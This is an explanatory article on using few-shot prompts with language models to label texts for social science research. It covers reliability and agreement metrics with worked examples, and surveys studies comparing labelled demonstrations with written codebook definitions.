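# Few-Shot Prompting for Text Classification: How the Number and Format of Examples Affect the Reliability of Labels from Language Models

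## Few-shot labelling and how label reliability is measured

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. Social scientists use it to turn speeches, news articles, survey answers or social media posts into data they can count, and they usually call the labelling annotation or coding. In the 2020s, researchers began to hand much of this work to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. One way to do this is few-shot prompting, in which the researcher writes a prompt that describes the task, shows a handful of texts with their correct labels, and ends with the text to be labelled. The model then supplies the label.

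Some of the terms used here come from human annotation. The label set is the fixed list of categories, such as yes and no, from which the coder, human or model, must choose. The codebook contains the written rules for applying each category, often with clarifications and worked examples. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, reproduce a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal that names the tutorial and includes reading "all the materials" scores 1, and a goal of reading all five articles on the course site scores 2.

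A gold label is the label that human coders have agreed on for a text, and researchers score the model against it. They normally collect gold labels for only a sample of the texts, because labelling every text by hand would make the model unnecessary. Fang and colleagues insist that the gold-labelled texts used for scoring be kept out of the prompt. Including them would inflate the model's score.

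### Anatomy of a few-shot prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many letters to a newspaper ask a public authority to do something. A complete prompt for one letter might read:

```
Decide whether the letter asks a public authority to take
some action. Answer with one word: yes or no.

Letter: The council should repair the bridge on Mill Lane
before winter.
Label: yes

Letter: My grandfather sold bread on this square for forty years.
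Label: no

Letter: Ministers must stop the closure of our village school.
Label: yes

Letter: The new timetable leaves nurses on the late shift
without a bus home.
Label:
```

The opening lines are the instruction, which contains the label set and a codebook of only one sentence. Three demonstrations follow, each a text with its correct label. The researcher took them from an example pool of letters that people had already labelled. The last letter is the query. The prompt ends where its label belongs, and the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. After three examples of the same pattern, "yes" and "no" are by far the most likely candidates. The most likely word may still be wrong. The bus letter complains without asking for anything, and neither the instruction nor the demonstrations make clear whether that counts.

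The number of demonstrations is called the shot count, written k, so here k = 3. Without the three labelled letters, the prompt would be zero-shot (k = 0), and the model would have only the instruction to guide it. Real prompts are usually longer than this one. Many give the model a role or include most of a codebook, and the template that Fang and colleagues recommend follows each demonstration's score with the reasoning for it. An output is invalid if the model answers "unclear" or writes a paragraph from which nobody can extract a yes or a no.

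Few-shot labelling does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are fixed in training and determine how the model responds to any input. The demonstrations affect the answer only because they are part of the input, so the researcher has to paste the same three in front of every letter. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a task, adjusts the weights themselves, typically using thousands of labelled examples.

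Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named and popularised few-shot prompting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They tested it with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit. They reported that more demonstrations were "usually but not always better", and they left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one it met in training.

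### Three things called reliability

Papers on labelling with language models use "reliability" to mean at least three different quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Repeat-run consistency is how often the same prompt and text receive the same label on repeated runs. It is often slightly below 100%, because most systems choose each word partly at random from the model's probabilities, and because the parallel arithmetic on graphics chips varies slightly between runs even with that randomness switched off. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measure it by labelling the same texts 30 times with one prompt and treating each run as a separate coder.

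Cross-prompt consistency is how often a text keeps its label when the researcher rewords or reformats the prompt, or swaps in other demonstrations. Barrie and colleagues use a paraphrasing program to produce the variants. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, writes twenty equivalent wordings and compares them two at a time. For prompts i and j and N texts, the pairwise agreement rate is

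$$\text{PAR}_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of texts to which prompts } i \text{ and } j \text{ give the same label}}{N}$$

Liu reports the average and spread over all 190 pairs of the twenty wordings. This calculation does not use gold labels. On a question-sorting task, rewording alone moved the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, between 0.55 and 0.81 when measured against gold labels.

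Agreement with humans is how closely the model's labels match those of people who read the same texts. It is the only one of these measures that gives evidence of whether the labels are correct, and it takes the most work because people have to label the texts.

Content analysts drew similar distinctions long before language models. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a program for coding documents, separates stability (one coder repeating the work), replicability (independent coders following the same instructions) and accuracy (correspondence with a trusted standard). He ranks evidence of accuracy highest, followed by replicability and then stability. Cross-prompt consistency resembles replicability, but it is a weaker test because the labels don't come from independent coders. Twenty wordings of a prompt sent to one model all use the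 same weights, so a systematic error in the model can appear in all twenty answers.

Labels can therefore be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Fang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing random from systematic error. Random error scatters labels in no particular direction, and re-running or rewording a prompt will expose much of it. Systematic error shifts labels the same way every time, so repeat runs will not reveal it. In their example, a model with its randomness setting at zero scored ten student dialogues for goal specificity. It matched the experts on three and scored exactly one point too high on the other seven. In one written explanation, it praised the goal as measurable and actionable as well as specific, so it was apparently scoring a broader concept than the codebook defined. Running the prompt again would most likely have produced the same seven mistakes. In later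 analysis, random error tends to obscure the relationships a researcher is looking for, while systematic error can produce a confident wrong answer even from a very large sample.

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, found the same split on a larger scale. They asked 14 models whether each of 1,350 financial news articles would have a positive or negative effect on a company's share price the next day. The prompt included two worked examples, and each model labelled every article five times. Most models gave five identical labels to between 88% and 98% of the articles. Their accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 when compared with a commercial news service's sentiment tags, but about 0.5, no better than chance, when compared with how the shares performed relative to the market on the next trading day. The second test is harsh, since share prices absorb public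 news quickly and perhaps nobody could have done better. Still, the same consistent labels matched an article's tone fairly well and did not predict its effect on the price.

### Scoring a model against a human coder

Return to the newspaper letters, and suppose that a human coder and a model have each labelled the same 100.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
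| Human: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two labels match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{15 + 70}{100} = 0.85$$

The F1 score looks at one category at a time and combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's yes labels that the human shares, 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the human's yes letters that the model found, 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

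$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 15}{2 \times 15 + 10 + 5} = 0.67$$

In the second form, the numerator is twice the number of shared yes labels, and the denominator adds to this the ten yes labels that only the model gave and the five that only the human gave. The formula leaves out the 70 letters that both labelled no. The same calculation for the category no gives 140/155, or 0.90. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which category it was calculated for. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which swapping the two categories changes F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 on identical predictions.

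To get a single number for the whole label set, researchers average the per-class scores, and there are two common ways to do it. The documentation of a widely used Python function, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1 score*, defines macro F1 as the unweighted mean over categories and weighted F1 as the mean weighted by the number of true instances of each. With C categories, of which category c has n_c texts out of N:

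$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} F_{1,c} = \frac{0.667 + 0.903}{2} = 0.785$$

$$\text{weighted } F_1 = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\, F_{1,c} = 0.2 \times 0.667 + 0.8 \times 0.903 = 0.856$$

Some papers also report micro F1, which is calculated from the pooled counts of all categories. When every text gets exactly one label from the set, micro F1 equals accuracy.

None of these figures allows for luck. Two coders who labelled letters without reading them would still match on many, particularly if both mostly wrote no. Cohen's kappa takes that chance agreement out. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) notes that kappa began as a measure of agreement between annotators, and that one can apply it to a classifier by treating the system and the true labels as two annotators. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement to expect by chance:

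$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The human labelled 20% of the letters yes and the model 25%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be yes on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of letters and both no on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.65. The observed agreement of 0.85 is 0.20 above chance, out of a possible 0.35, so kappa is 0.20/0.35 = 0.57. This is just below the range of 0.61 to 0.80 that is labelled "substantial" in a common convention cited by Megahed and colleagues.

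Krippendorff's alpha has the same aim but starts from disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes it as one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement within texts to the baseline disagreement that the overall distribution of labels would produce. The coders disagree on 15% of the letters. Two labels drawn at random from all 200, of which 45 are yes, differ about 35% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.15/0.35, which again comes to 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

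Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa calculates its baseline from each coder's own labelling habits, so coders who disagree systematically can score higher than they should. If all 15 disagreements in the letters example had been cases where the model answered yes and the human no, accuracy would still be 0.85. Alpha would still be 0.57, because the pool would still hold 45 yes labels. Kappa would rise to 0.58, even though the model would now be biased as well as inaccurate. The difference is tiny here, and with two coders and a yes-or-no label, the choice between kappa and alpha rarely changes a conclusion.

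The main advantages of Krippendorff's alpha are practical. It works with any number of coders, allows for missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on an ordered scale as less serious than large ones. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Treating the scale as ordered gave an alpha of 0.76, while treating its points as unrelated categories gave 0.48. A study that reports alpha should therefore state which version it used.

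Studies also need a rule for handling invalid outputs. In the share-price study, about 2.4% of the answers were words such as "neutral" that the prompt had ruled out. Megahed and colleagues counted these as errors when measuring accuracy, but calculated repeat-run consistency both with and without them. The choice can greatly affect the result for a single text. If a model returns three invalid answers and two positives, its agreement is 40% when the invalid answers stay in the denominator and 100% when they are dropped.

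### When one category is rare

An accuracy of 0.85, an F1 for yes of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.57 all describe the same 100 letters. They differ because the categories are uneven. Accuracy counts every letter equally, so it mostly reflects the 80 letters that the human labelled no, 70 of which the model also labelled no. F1 for yes ignores those 70, so the model's 10 false alarms are large relative to the 15 hits that remain. Kappa includes the 70 but discounts most of them as agreement expected by chance.

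The gap is wider for rarer categories. If there are ten times as many no letters but the same 20 yes letters, and the model's error rates stay the same, it still finds 15 of the 20 yes letters but raises 100 false alarms among the 800 no letters. The last column below shows the results for a program that answers no to every letter.

| Measure | Model, 100 letters (20% yes) | Same model, 820 letters (2.4% yes) | Always "no", 820 letters |
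|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| F1 for yes | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 | 0.785 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.856 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 rise as the category becomes rarer, and both are highest for the program that finds no letters. The other four measures fall. *Performance metrics in machine learning* shows the same pattern: as the positive class grew rarer, accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900, while F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016 and kappa from 0.700 to 0.014. Weighted F1 is the easiest to misread. It weights each category's F1 by the category's size, so the largest category has the most influence on the score, although the name suggests a correction for imbalance. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes it as behaving similarly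 to accuracy and questions why anyone would prefer it, since it is harder to interpret. The problem is easy to miss with more than two categories. In a three-class example from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, with 800 of 1,000 cases in one class, accuracy is 0.890 and weighted F1 is 0.888, but macro F1 is 0.707 because the smallest class has an F1 of only 0.444.

Some statisticians draw the opposite conclusion. They would point out that the model's error rates were the same for the 820 letters as for the 100, so the coefficient's drop from 0.57 to 0.19 comes from the mix of letters and not from the model. Gwet's AC1, one of the coefficients that Megahed and colleagues compute, avoids this by estimating chance agreement differently, and it gives 0.85 for the 820 letters. Which number is more useful depends on what the labels are for. The 0.19 is the better warning for anyone who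 wants to read the letters the model flagged, because 100 of the 115 are false alarms, and for anyone who wants to know how common such letters are, because the model's labels give 14% and the human's give 2.4%.

The pattern also occurs between human coders. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Pairs of students agreed on 90% of texts when judging whether a text concerned commercial issues, yet alpha was only 0.37. For gun control, they agreed on 72%, and alpha was higher, at 0.41. In four studies with fewer than 14% positive labels, raw agreement exceeded 85% while alpha stayed below 0.45. With so few positive texts in a sample of 100, one changed label can shift alpha substantially, so these individual values are somewhat uncertain.

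### What the human labels are worth

All these scores measure how closely the model's labels match a human's, and none of them depends on which labels are the human's. Swapping the human and the model in the table of 100 letters leaves accuracy, F1 for yes, kappa and alpha unchanged. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when the two disagree, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings. A comparison with one set of gold labels cannot distinguish these cases, so it does not show that the bus letter allows both readings.

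Across the 14 studies, agreement among the three students varied widely by task, from an alpha of 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where they did no better than chance. The students had no training and did not discuss hard cases, so a better-prepared team would probably have done better. The models tended to agree more with the students in studies where the students agreed more with each other. In the half of the studies where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other half, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

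A model's agreement score should therefore be compared with the agreement among human annotators. In the pilot for Fang and colleagues' student-goal task, four expert annotators reached an agreement above 0.85. The 0.57 from the newspaper letters would be a poor result on a task like that, but about as high as could be expected from a model on a task where trained coders reach only 0.6 with each other.

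## What demonstrations add to written definitions

In the newspaper-letters prompt, the labelled letters repeat part of the instruction and add to it. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separate four things that a demonstration can supply. The yes or no after each letter shows the label set. The layout, with "Label:" and a single word, shows the form of the output. The letters show what kind of text to expect, in this case short pieces about village life and public services. Pairing the bridge letter with yes and the bread letter with no illustrates the rule that links text to label.

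In a demonstration, only the pairing of a text with its label shows how to apply the categories, as a codebook does. One line of instruction can supply the label set and the output format. A researcher who has already written definitions therefore needs to know how much the pairings add, and whether the model follows the definitions or the pairings if they conflict.

### Do the labels have to be right?

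Min and colleagues tested whether a model learns a task from its demonstrations, a question Brown and colleagues had left open, by corrupting one aspect of the demonstrations at a time. They used six language models, the smallest with 774 million weights and the largest GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations and the text to be labelled, with no codebook.

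When Min and colleagues replaced the gold labels in the demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the label set, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average for classification. Replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the label set, the kind of text and the format, and that the model gets the rule for assigning labels largely from elsewhere.

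Yoo and colleagues re-examined these experiments in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) and argued that correct labels do matter in some settings. An average over many models and datasets can hide cases where the labels matter a great deal. In Min and colleagues' own results, for example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Random labels are also a weak test. On a yes-or-no task a random label is right half the time, so 16 randomly labelled letters illustrate no rule. Flipped labels are a stronger test because they consistently illustrate the opposite of the true rule, with every plea for action labelled no and every reminiscence labelled yes. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels and kept scoring the answers against the true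 ones, so a falling score meant the model was following the demonstrations. Large models' scores fell as the share of flipped labels grew. Small models scored lower to begin with, but flipping the labels hardly changed their scores.

The original GPT-3 models mostly did not show the trend, probably because even the largest struggled to beat guessing on many tasks. On SUBJ, a dataset for telling subjective from objective sentences, models of every size followed the flipped labels, and Wei and colleagues could not say why. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gives similar results for the LLaMA and Falcon models. Over 100 runs, when a model had beaten guessing with the correct labels, flipping them usually lowered its scores significantly.

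Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds best for the smaller models of its time. It is probably a poor guide to the much larger models that many researchers now use for annotation, where a mislabelled demonstration is likely to do more harm.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the rule

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with some degree of belief in each of several hypotheses and revises it as evidence arrives. The hypotheses here are hidden concepts that the model picked up in training, and the demonstrations are evidence about which concept the prompt calls for. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, write a version of this idea for models that answer questions about images. Adapted to labelling texts, it is

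$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x, D)$$

Here x is the text to be labelled, y a label, D the set of k demonstrations and θ a candidate rule. The model's probability for a label is an average of what each rule would predict, weighted by how plausible the rule is given the prompt. If the texts and labels are independent once the rule is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the weights:

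$$p(\theta \mid x, D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\; p(x \mid \theta) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i \mid \theta)\; p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

The term p(θ) is the weight a rule has before any demonstration, and it comes from training and the written instruction. Each demonstration then contributes a factor for its text and a factor for its label.

The formula can be applied to the bus letter from the earlier example. Suppose a strict rule counts only explicit requests, while a loose rule also counts complaints about a public service. The strict rule starts with a weight of 0.4 and the loose rule with 0.6, and a complaint without a request gets the label no with probability 0.9 under the strict rule and 0.2 under the loose one. The three labelled letters fit both rules equally well, so they don't change the weights, and the probability of no for the bus letter is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Adding one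 such complaint labelled no raises the weight of the strict rule to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75 and the probability of no to 0.73. A second raises them to 0.93 and 0.85. A sentence in the codebook that excludes complaints could have the same effect by changing the starting weights. On this account, a demonstration is most useful when it distinguishes between rules that the definition leaves open.

The formula also explains the label experiments. Random labels fit every candidate rule about equally badly, so their factors roughly cancel and the outcome depends on the starting weights and the texts. Flipped labels favour the reversed rule, but that rule starts with very little weight. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) treats flipped labels, and invented ones such as "foo" and "bar", as cases of the same updating, and notes that how quickly a model adapts depends on its number of parameters. The formula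 does not predict that dependence because it describes an ideal reasoner, and the small models in Wei and colleagues' experiments fell well short of one.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on cases where the evidence conflicts with what a model learned in training, such as a picture of a three-legged peacock, which a model may describe as having two legs. With 16 demonstrations, a model with 235 billion weights gained 27.2 points on these pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the odd pictures. Shuffling the labels made little difference to these smaller models. The results may not carry over to text labelling, but the pattern by size matches the one Wei and colleagues found.

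### Adding examples to a full codebook

The experiments with random or flipped labels don't show how much demonstrations help someone who already has a codebook. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) addresses that case with three codebooks that experimental economists wrote for human coders. One sorts chat messages from a public goods game into promises and empty talk. In this game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The other two codebooks rate how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in a set of coordination games. A level-0 player does not reason about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, and so on.

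Two people had independently labelled every message, and Çelebi and Penczynski kept only those whose two labels matched: 1,494 for promises, 493 for the voting game and 851 for the coordination games. They split each codebook into category definitions, a description of the experiment, the theory behind the categories, and worked examples, then varied how much of each part went into the prompt. They tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open-weight Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba with 397 billion and 9 billion weights. They called the models 703,253 times in March and April 2026.

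The prompts ranged from a minimal one, with a one-line description of the categories, to the full written codebook, word for word except for matters such as payment and software instructions. The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy with and without the codebook's worked examples. The second row is the minimal prompt's accuracy plus the reported gains.

| Prompt for GPT 5.4 | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
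|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Minimal plus examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full codebook, no examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook plus examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

Adding examples to the minimal prompt gained 16.6, 37.4 and 20.4 points on the three tasks. Adding them to the full codebook gained 14.0, 2.6 and 0.7 points, and only the 14.0-point gain was statistically significant. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that definitions and examples partly substitute for each other, because both carry information about what the categories mean.

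The voting game shows most clearly that examples and written definitions can substitute for each other. From a starting accuracy of 47.4%, definitions and the other written parts alone added 33.9 points, examples alone added 37.4, and the two together added 36.6. The separate gains could not have added up in full, since that would put accuracy at 118.7%, but the 100% ceiling does not explain the whole shortfall because the combination reached only 84.0%. In the coordination games, the written codebook did more than the examples could, adding 11.6 points even when the prompt already included examples.

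On the promises task, by contrast, examples helped much more than definitions. Compared with a single line, the full written codebook improved results by one point and 21 examples improved them by 16.6. Çelebi and Penczynski call promises a recognition-heavy task, since "promise" is an ordinary concept that appears constantly in a model's training data. That explains why the written definitions add little, but not why the examples add so much. The examples likely help by showing where these coders drew the line between a promise and empty talk, which the ordinary concept leaves unclear. Consistent with this, the two coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 on this task before they resolved their disagreements.

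The study cannot establish that examples help on familiar concepts and definitions help on technical ones, because the codebooks also differed in how many examples they contained. By Çelebi and Penczynski's count, the promises codebook had 10.5 per label, the voting-game codebook 3.25 and the coordination-game codebook 1.25. The gain from adding examples to the full codebook fell in the same order. Either the type of task or the number of examples could explain this, and the authors say their design cannot separate the two. Separating them would require varying the number of examples within a single task.

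The pattern is also less regular in the other models' accuracy tables, although Çelebi and Penczynski report the same steady decline for all four models. With the full codebook, examples raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy by 20.5 points on promises, 0.6 on the voting game and 3.2 on the coordination games. For GPT 5.4-nano, the gains were 7.7, 8.1 and 1.8. In every model, examples helped least, or close to least, where the codebook contained only a few.

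### Why reasoning did not fill the gap

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether this reduces the need for a codebook, using GPT 5.4 at a high reasoning setting and without examples. Adding reasoning to the minimal prompt raised accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 on the coordination games, but lowered it by 11.5 on the voting game. Adding it to the full codebook changed accuracy by −1.2, 0.0 and +1.2 points on the same three tasks, and none of these changes was significant. With reasoning on, the codebook still raised accuracy by 46.7 points on the voting game and 11.6 on the coordination games.

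The loss on the voting game is the most instructive result. The minimal prompt asked for a level of strategic thinking without explaining the levels, and reasoning cannot supply a convention that is absent from the prompt and rare in the training data. More reasoning with the wrong convention can make the errors more systematic, although the study did not test this. Smaller models gained more from reasoning, which added 6.5 to 9.4 points to their results on promises when the prompt included the codebook. On the strategic-thinking tasks, their gains from reasoning disappeared once the prompt also contained the examples.

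Çelebi and Penczynski describe their material as a best case. The players wrote under fixed rules with a narrow vocabulary, and the codebooks were based on formal theory and spelled out the boundary cases. Dropping the messages on which the coders disagreed also removed many of the hardest ones. GPT 5.4 reached 82% to 88% with everything in the prompt, but GPT 5.4-nano and the smaller Qwen fell to around 70% on the coordination games. Examples could well help more with tweets or parliamentary speeches coded with a less detailed codebook.

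### Descriptions, notes and examples in eight combinations

*Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) tested prompts on two political science tasks. In one, models sorted the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics, plus a category for private bills. In the other, they decided whether a survey answer about the country's most important problem was emotional or neutral. The study used eight prompts, which included or left out label descriptions, short notes and labelled examples in every combination. The notes for the bills covered known problem cases, such as abortion bills, which belong under civil rights but which the models tended to file under health. The only note for the survey answers was that about 75% of the labels should be neutral.

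The table gives weighted F1 when each prompt contained one text to be labelled.

| In the prompt besides the labels | Bills, GPT-4o | Bills, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Emotion, GPT-4o | Emotion, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.494 |
| Examples | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.894 | 0.770 |
| Notes | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.809 | 0.671 |
| Descriptions | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.885 | 0.733 |
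| Notes and examples | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.879 | 0.755 |
| Descriptions and examples | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Descriptions and notes | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.877 | 0.804 |
| All of them | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On the bills, examples alone did almost nothing for GPT-4o, while descriptions alone raised its score by 0.051. The examples were mostly two titles per topic, and two titles can't convey the breadth of a category such as domestic commerce, which runs from banking and bankruptcy to tourism and disaster relief. The description lists these subjects. On the emotion task, nine examples for two categories helped as much as a definition, and they helped Gemini rather more. The best single component gave most of the gain from all three together, except for Gemini on the emotion task, where each component added something. Several combinations scored slightly lower than combinations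 with fewer components. Differences of a few thousandths are probably run-to-run noise.

Gunes and colleagues also placed many survey answers in one prompt and asked for all the labels at once. Given only the label names, Gemini scored 0.494 with one answer per prompt and 0.882 with 300. Adding examples to the 300-answer prompts raised the score only to 0.886. A plausible explanation is that the other 299 answers, though unlabelled, showed the model the usual range of emotion in such answers, which is part of what demonstrations provide. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the texts in a demonstration matter apart from their labels. GPT-4o gained much less from the larger batches, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

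Descriptions also helped more than examples on a harder kind of material. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) asked four models to mark nine features, such as whether the writer mentions a possible exploit, in 263 comments on vulnerable computer code. They built up the prompts in the order in which human coders usually work, from the features' names alone to a codebook with examples and then cases on which the coders had disagreed. Only the descriptions of the features improved the results markedly. The improvement varied across features and was too small for the models to replace a human coder reliably.

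*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and demonstrations on political event coding, where a model must classify what one actor did to another. For example, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. With 15 categories and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average macro F1 was 0.457 with label names alone and 0.490 with demonstrations but no full definitions. Short definitions brought it to 0.574. A richer codebook with worked examples, boundary notes and rules for confusable cases reached 0.633, but these were all added at once, so the results don't show how much of the last gain came from the examples.

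On a second task with only two categories, cooperation and conflict, demonstrations scored 0.790 and the rich codebook 0.794. This resembles the contrast between Gunes and colleagues' results on bills and on survey answers. A few examples can replace a definition when there are two broad categories, but they help much less when there are many narrow ones with rules about tense or intention.

### Errors that neither definitions nor examples correct

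Some mistakes survive whatever the researcher adds. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models label toxic or hateful messages in five datasets, each with its own definition of the offence. Average accuracy was 80.3% with the task name alone, 82.0% with the dataset's definition, 81.5% with four random demonstrations and 81.6% with both. They then counted how often a fuller prompt corrected a label that the model had got wrong with the bare task name:

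$$\text{rescue rate} = P(\text{correct with the fuller prompt} \mid \text{wrong at zero-shot})$$

The prompts corrected 34.8% of the models' errors. That alone should have raised accuracy by almost seven points, but none of these prompts raised the average by even two, so the added material must also have turned many correct labels into wrong ones. High-confidence errors were the hardest to correct. The prompts corrected about half of the errors with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only a fifth of those above 90%.

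Casanova and colleagues trace much of this to the concept of toxicity that a model brings from training. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation came to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations were more accurate on the same dataset, with a partial correlation of 0.41 across 54 combinations of model and dataset. The starting concept still predicted accuracy when the models were given four demonstrations, and the correlation rose to 0.62. In the Bayesian account, four demonstrations are too little evidence to outweigh a strong starting weight. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not show that the starting concept causes the errors.

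### When definitions and demonstrations disagree

So far the definitions and demonstrations have agreed, so a correct label doesn't show which of them the model used. It might have used neither, since a label name such as "protest" already suggests what belongs under it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made these sources conflict in three political datasets. The Crowd Counting Consortium's data are news reports of protests in the United States. BFRS contains reports of political violence in Pakistan, in 12 categories. The Manifesto data are sentences from party platforms, in 49 categories after some were merged.

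Mishra and colleagues used no demonstrations in their audit. They kept every definition intact but moved it to a different label, so that the label "rally" might carry the definition of a march. A text that humans had labelled "rally" then has two possible answers. The original label is "rally", but the codebook in the prompt requires the label that now carries the definition of a rally. They sorted the outputs of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, by which of the two answers they matched. The table averages ten rearrangements, each tested on 1,000 texts per dataset.

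| Dataset | Matches the reassigned definition | Matches the original label | Another label | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

The model rarely followed the definitions it was given. It did not simply ignore the codebook, because on two datasets it most often chose a label that neither the original nor the reassigned definitions support. The contradiction seems to have disrupted its labeling as much as it revealed a preference for one mapping. The problem persisted in a larger model, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. In a smaller check with one rearrangement and 200 texts per dataset, it matched the reassigned definition on 24.5% of the US protest reports, 24.5% of the Pakistan reports and none of the platform sentences.

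Fine-tuning raised ordinary scores but mostly strengthened the models' tendency to use the original labels. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on each dataset's human labels and repeated the audit. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 points, while agreement with the reassigned definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2.0 points.

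He and colleagues ran a similar test on event coding. With the rich codebook, their models scored a weighted F1 of only 0.081 against the reassigned labels. That figure is harder to interpret because the prompts still used the original names in the instruction and in parts of the codebook. When the original names were replaced with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, the models scored 0.519 with the rich codebook and 0.152 with demonstrations without full definitions. The leftover names complicate this comparison too, but it suggests that small models use definitions when a label's name is uninformative.

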